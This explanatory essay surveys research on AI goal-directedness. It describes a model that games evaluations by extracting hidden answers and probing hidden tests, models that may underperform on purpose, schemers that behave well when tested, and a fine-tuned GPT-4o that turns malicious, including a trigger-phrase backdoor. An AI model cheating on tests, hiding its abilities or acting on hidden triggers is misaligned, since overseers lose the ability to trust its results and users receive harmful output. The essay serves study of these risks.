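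The goal-directedness scores also differed from ordinary performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but when they also had to plan the towers, they did no better than the other models and so received lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't close the gap. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

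Long conversations can confuse language models, so Everitt and colleagues checked whether this explained the gap. They took the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so conversation length did not fully explain the gap. A weakness in organising the work could be part of the explanation, although the models' written reasoning nearly always included the right plan.

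The method relies on models doing their best on the short subtasks. If a model also holds back there, its measured ability will be too low, and its score on the larger task will be too high. A model that hid the same ability in both would appear to be trying but unable. A low score shows only that the model isn't fully pursuing the *assigned* goal. It may be very effectively pursuing other aims that its developers trained into it, such as keeping answers short or finishing quickly. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same difficulty with an agent that prefers the cold.

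### Looking for the goal inside the system

A mistaken belief and a different goal can lead to the same wrong move. If the engineer could find out what the system believed, she might know which one caused the move. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through simulated mazes towards a goal square.

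The first test compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. The model chose worse moves in larger mazes and in those with more walls. It did equally well on rotated or reflected versions of a maze, so it did not seem to depend on a particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The model also went after keys it didn't need. In mazes with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves might think getting keys was one of its goals. It might instead have learned that keys are usually useful, or have misjudged what this maze required.

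Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions broadly fitted this internal map. A move that is wrong in the real maze but right on the internal map suggests that the model was heading for the goal but was mistaken about where things were, which is a failure of ability.

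Probing a model is a better way to tell ability and goals apart than counting its successes, but so far it has worked only on a simple task in which the experimenters supplied the goal. A probe that finds the location of the goal square shows that the model keeps track of the square. It doesn't show that the model is trying to get there for its own sake, since a system can also keep track of something in order to avoid it.

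### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

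Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

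| Runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR warns that none of these figures is a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results, and discarding the runs that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

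The scoring rule can matter a lot. For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three.

- Count cheating as failure: 3 out of 10, or 30%.
- Discard cheating: 3 out of 6, or 50%.
- Count cheating as success: 7 out of 10, or 70%.

The model did the same things in each case, but the results differ because the first rule measures how often it achieved what the testers wanted, while the last measures how often it got its work marked as correct. We can't use the goal-achievement definition to choose a rule until we decide whose goal counts. Cheating is a failure if we want to know how useful the model is to an honest customer, but it was effective if the model's own aim was to pass the test.

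Even then, the 270-hour figure would be a poor measure of the model's general ability. Finding the answer to a 40-hour task in a badly protected file may take half an hour, so success doesn't show that the model could do 40 hours' worth of work. The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR judged from other test results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

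METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would be more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Less bad behaviour could mean either that a model's goals had improved or that it had become better at hiding them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, but METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

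### Whether the errors have an aim

Some of a system's failures may not serve any goal. If a delivery system mistakenly takes every parcel for 12 High Street to number 21, someone might suspect that its goal is to deliver them there. They would be much less likely to suspect this kind of goal if it left the parcels at a different wrong house each time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used this difference to study how models fail. They ran each model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

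error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and a value near 1 means its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors came from variance. The pattern also appeared when they compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question, which differed little in accuracy, so it doesn't seem to be only an effect of harder questions usually taking longer.

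Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

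Some researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, the argument for AI risk is less worrying in one respect, because it usually depends on an agent that makes long plans for a stable goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, objects that error-incoherence is a share of the error and does not measure how large the error is.

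| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Newer | 1 | 3 | 4 | 75% |

The newer model is three times as "incoherent" but makes a tenth of the error, and in ordinary English most people would call it the more coherent one. RobertM also points out that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a different aim. The small models that imitated the step-by-step program had high bias because they couldn't follow it, and nobody thinks they were pursuing another goal. A reply on behalf of the paper agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The current version uses "error-incoherence", a narrower term than the "incoherence" that RobertM quoted.

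Other critics question what the experiments can show. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the paper's conclusion, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the paper, rejects the complaint that it ignores models that scheme against their makers. He argues that such a model would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome its makers didn't want. This is right if the measurements include times when the model acts on its plan, but a schemer that behaved perfectly during tests would show no bias in them.

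Hägele and colleagues also argue that only a tiny share of possible systems act as optimisers of a fixed objective, so developers shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which developers have built by training for it. Companies are now putting considerable effort into training systems to finish long, difficult tasks.

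*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports an earlier suggestion of Sohl-Dickstein's that helps connect these results with the definition of intelligence. He suggested that an agent's effective capability on an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently has an effective capability of 30, while one with a capability of 40 that applies 90% has 36. The goal-achievement definition measures something like this product. By that definition, a very knowledgeable model that keeps losing track of what it is doing would not be highly intelligent, and one that reliably completed month-long projects would have to be coherent enough to do so. The Hot Mess results are therefore a reason to doubt that today's models are highly intelligent in this sense, but not a reason to think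 that a highly intelligent model would be safe.

### What training does to goals and abilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models which outcome they preferred in many pairs, then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Larger models' choices fitted such a function better and contradicted one another less often. This is compatible with Hägele's results, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make scattered mistakes in a long piece of work. The greater consistency may also be partly due to ability, since a weak model might contradict itself because it misunderstood the options. And a model that consistently says it prefers an outcome may do little to bring it about.

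Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of different models became more alike as the models became more capable. This might support the view that intelligence brings particular goals, but the similarity could also have causes unrelated to intelligence, because large language models learn from much of the same text and go through similar training. The finding also shows only which combinations of intelligence and goals are common, so it doesn't rule out others.

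Changing a single model is a better way to test whether goals and abilities can vary separately. Betley and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), although they began with a narrow skill. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about how AI should treat people. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or declared that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

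Betley and colleagues trained a capable model to write a certain kind of code, and its behavior also changed in conversations unrelated to code. The result supports the orthogonality thesis in one way, because a small amount of training made the model behave much worse but left it capable. It also shows that developers may not be able to adjust goals and skills one at a time, as they could in a machine with a separate utility function.

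The skill itself doesn't seem to have caused the wider change. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the model learned to write similar code without the wider change. Apparently, what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions matters as well as what they teach it to do. The altered model still behaved well most of the time, and its bad answers did not obviously serve a single plan, so it would be too simple to say that the model acquired an evil goal.

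Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. That model gave the malicious answers only when the phrase was present. An engineer who didn't know the phrase could have tested the model's abilities and conduct at length and found nothing wrong.
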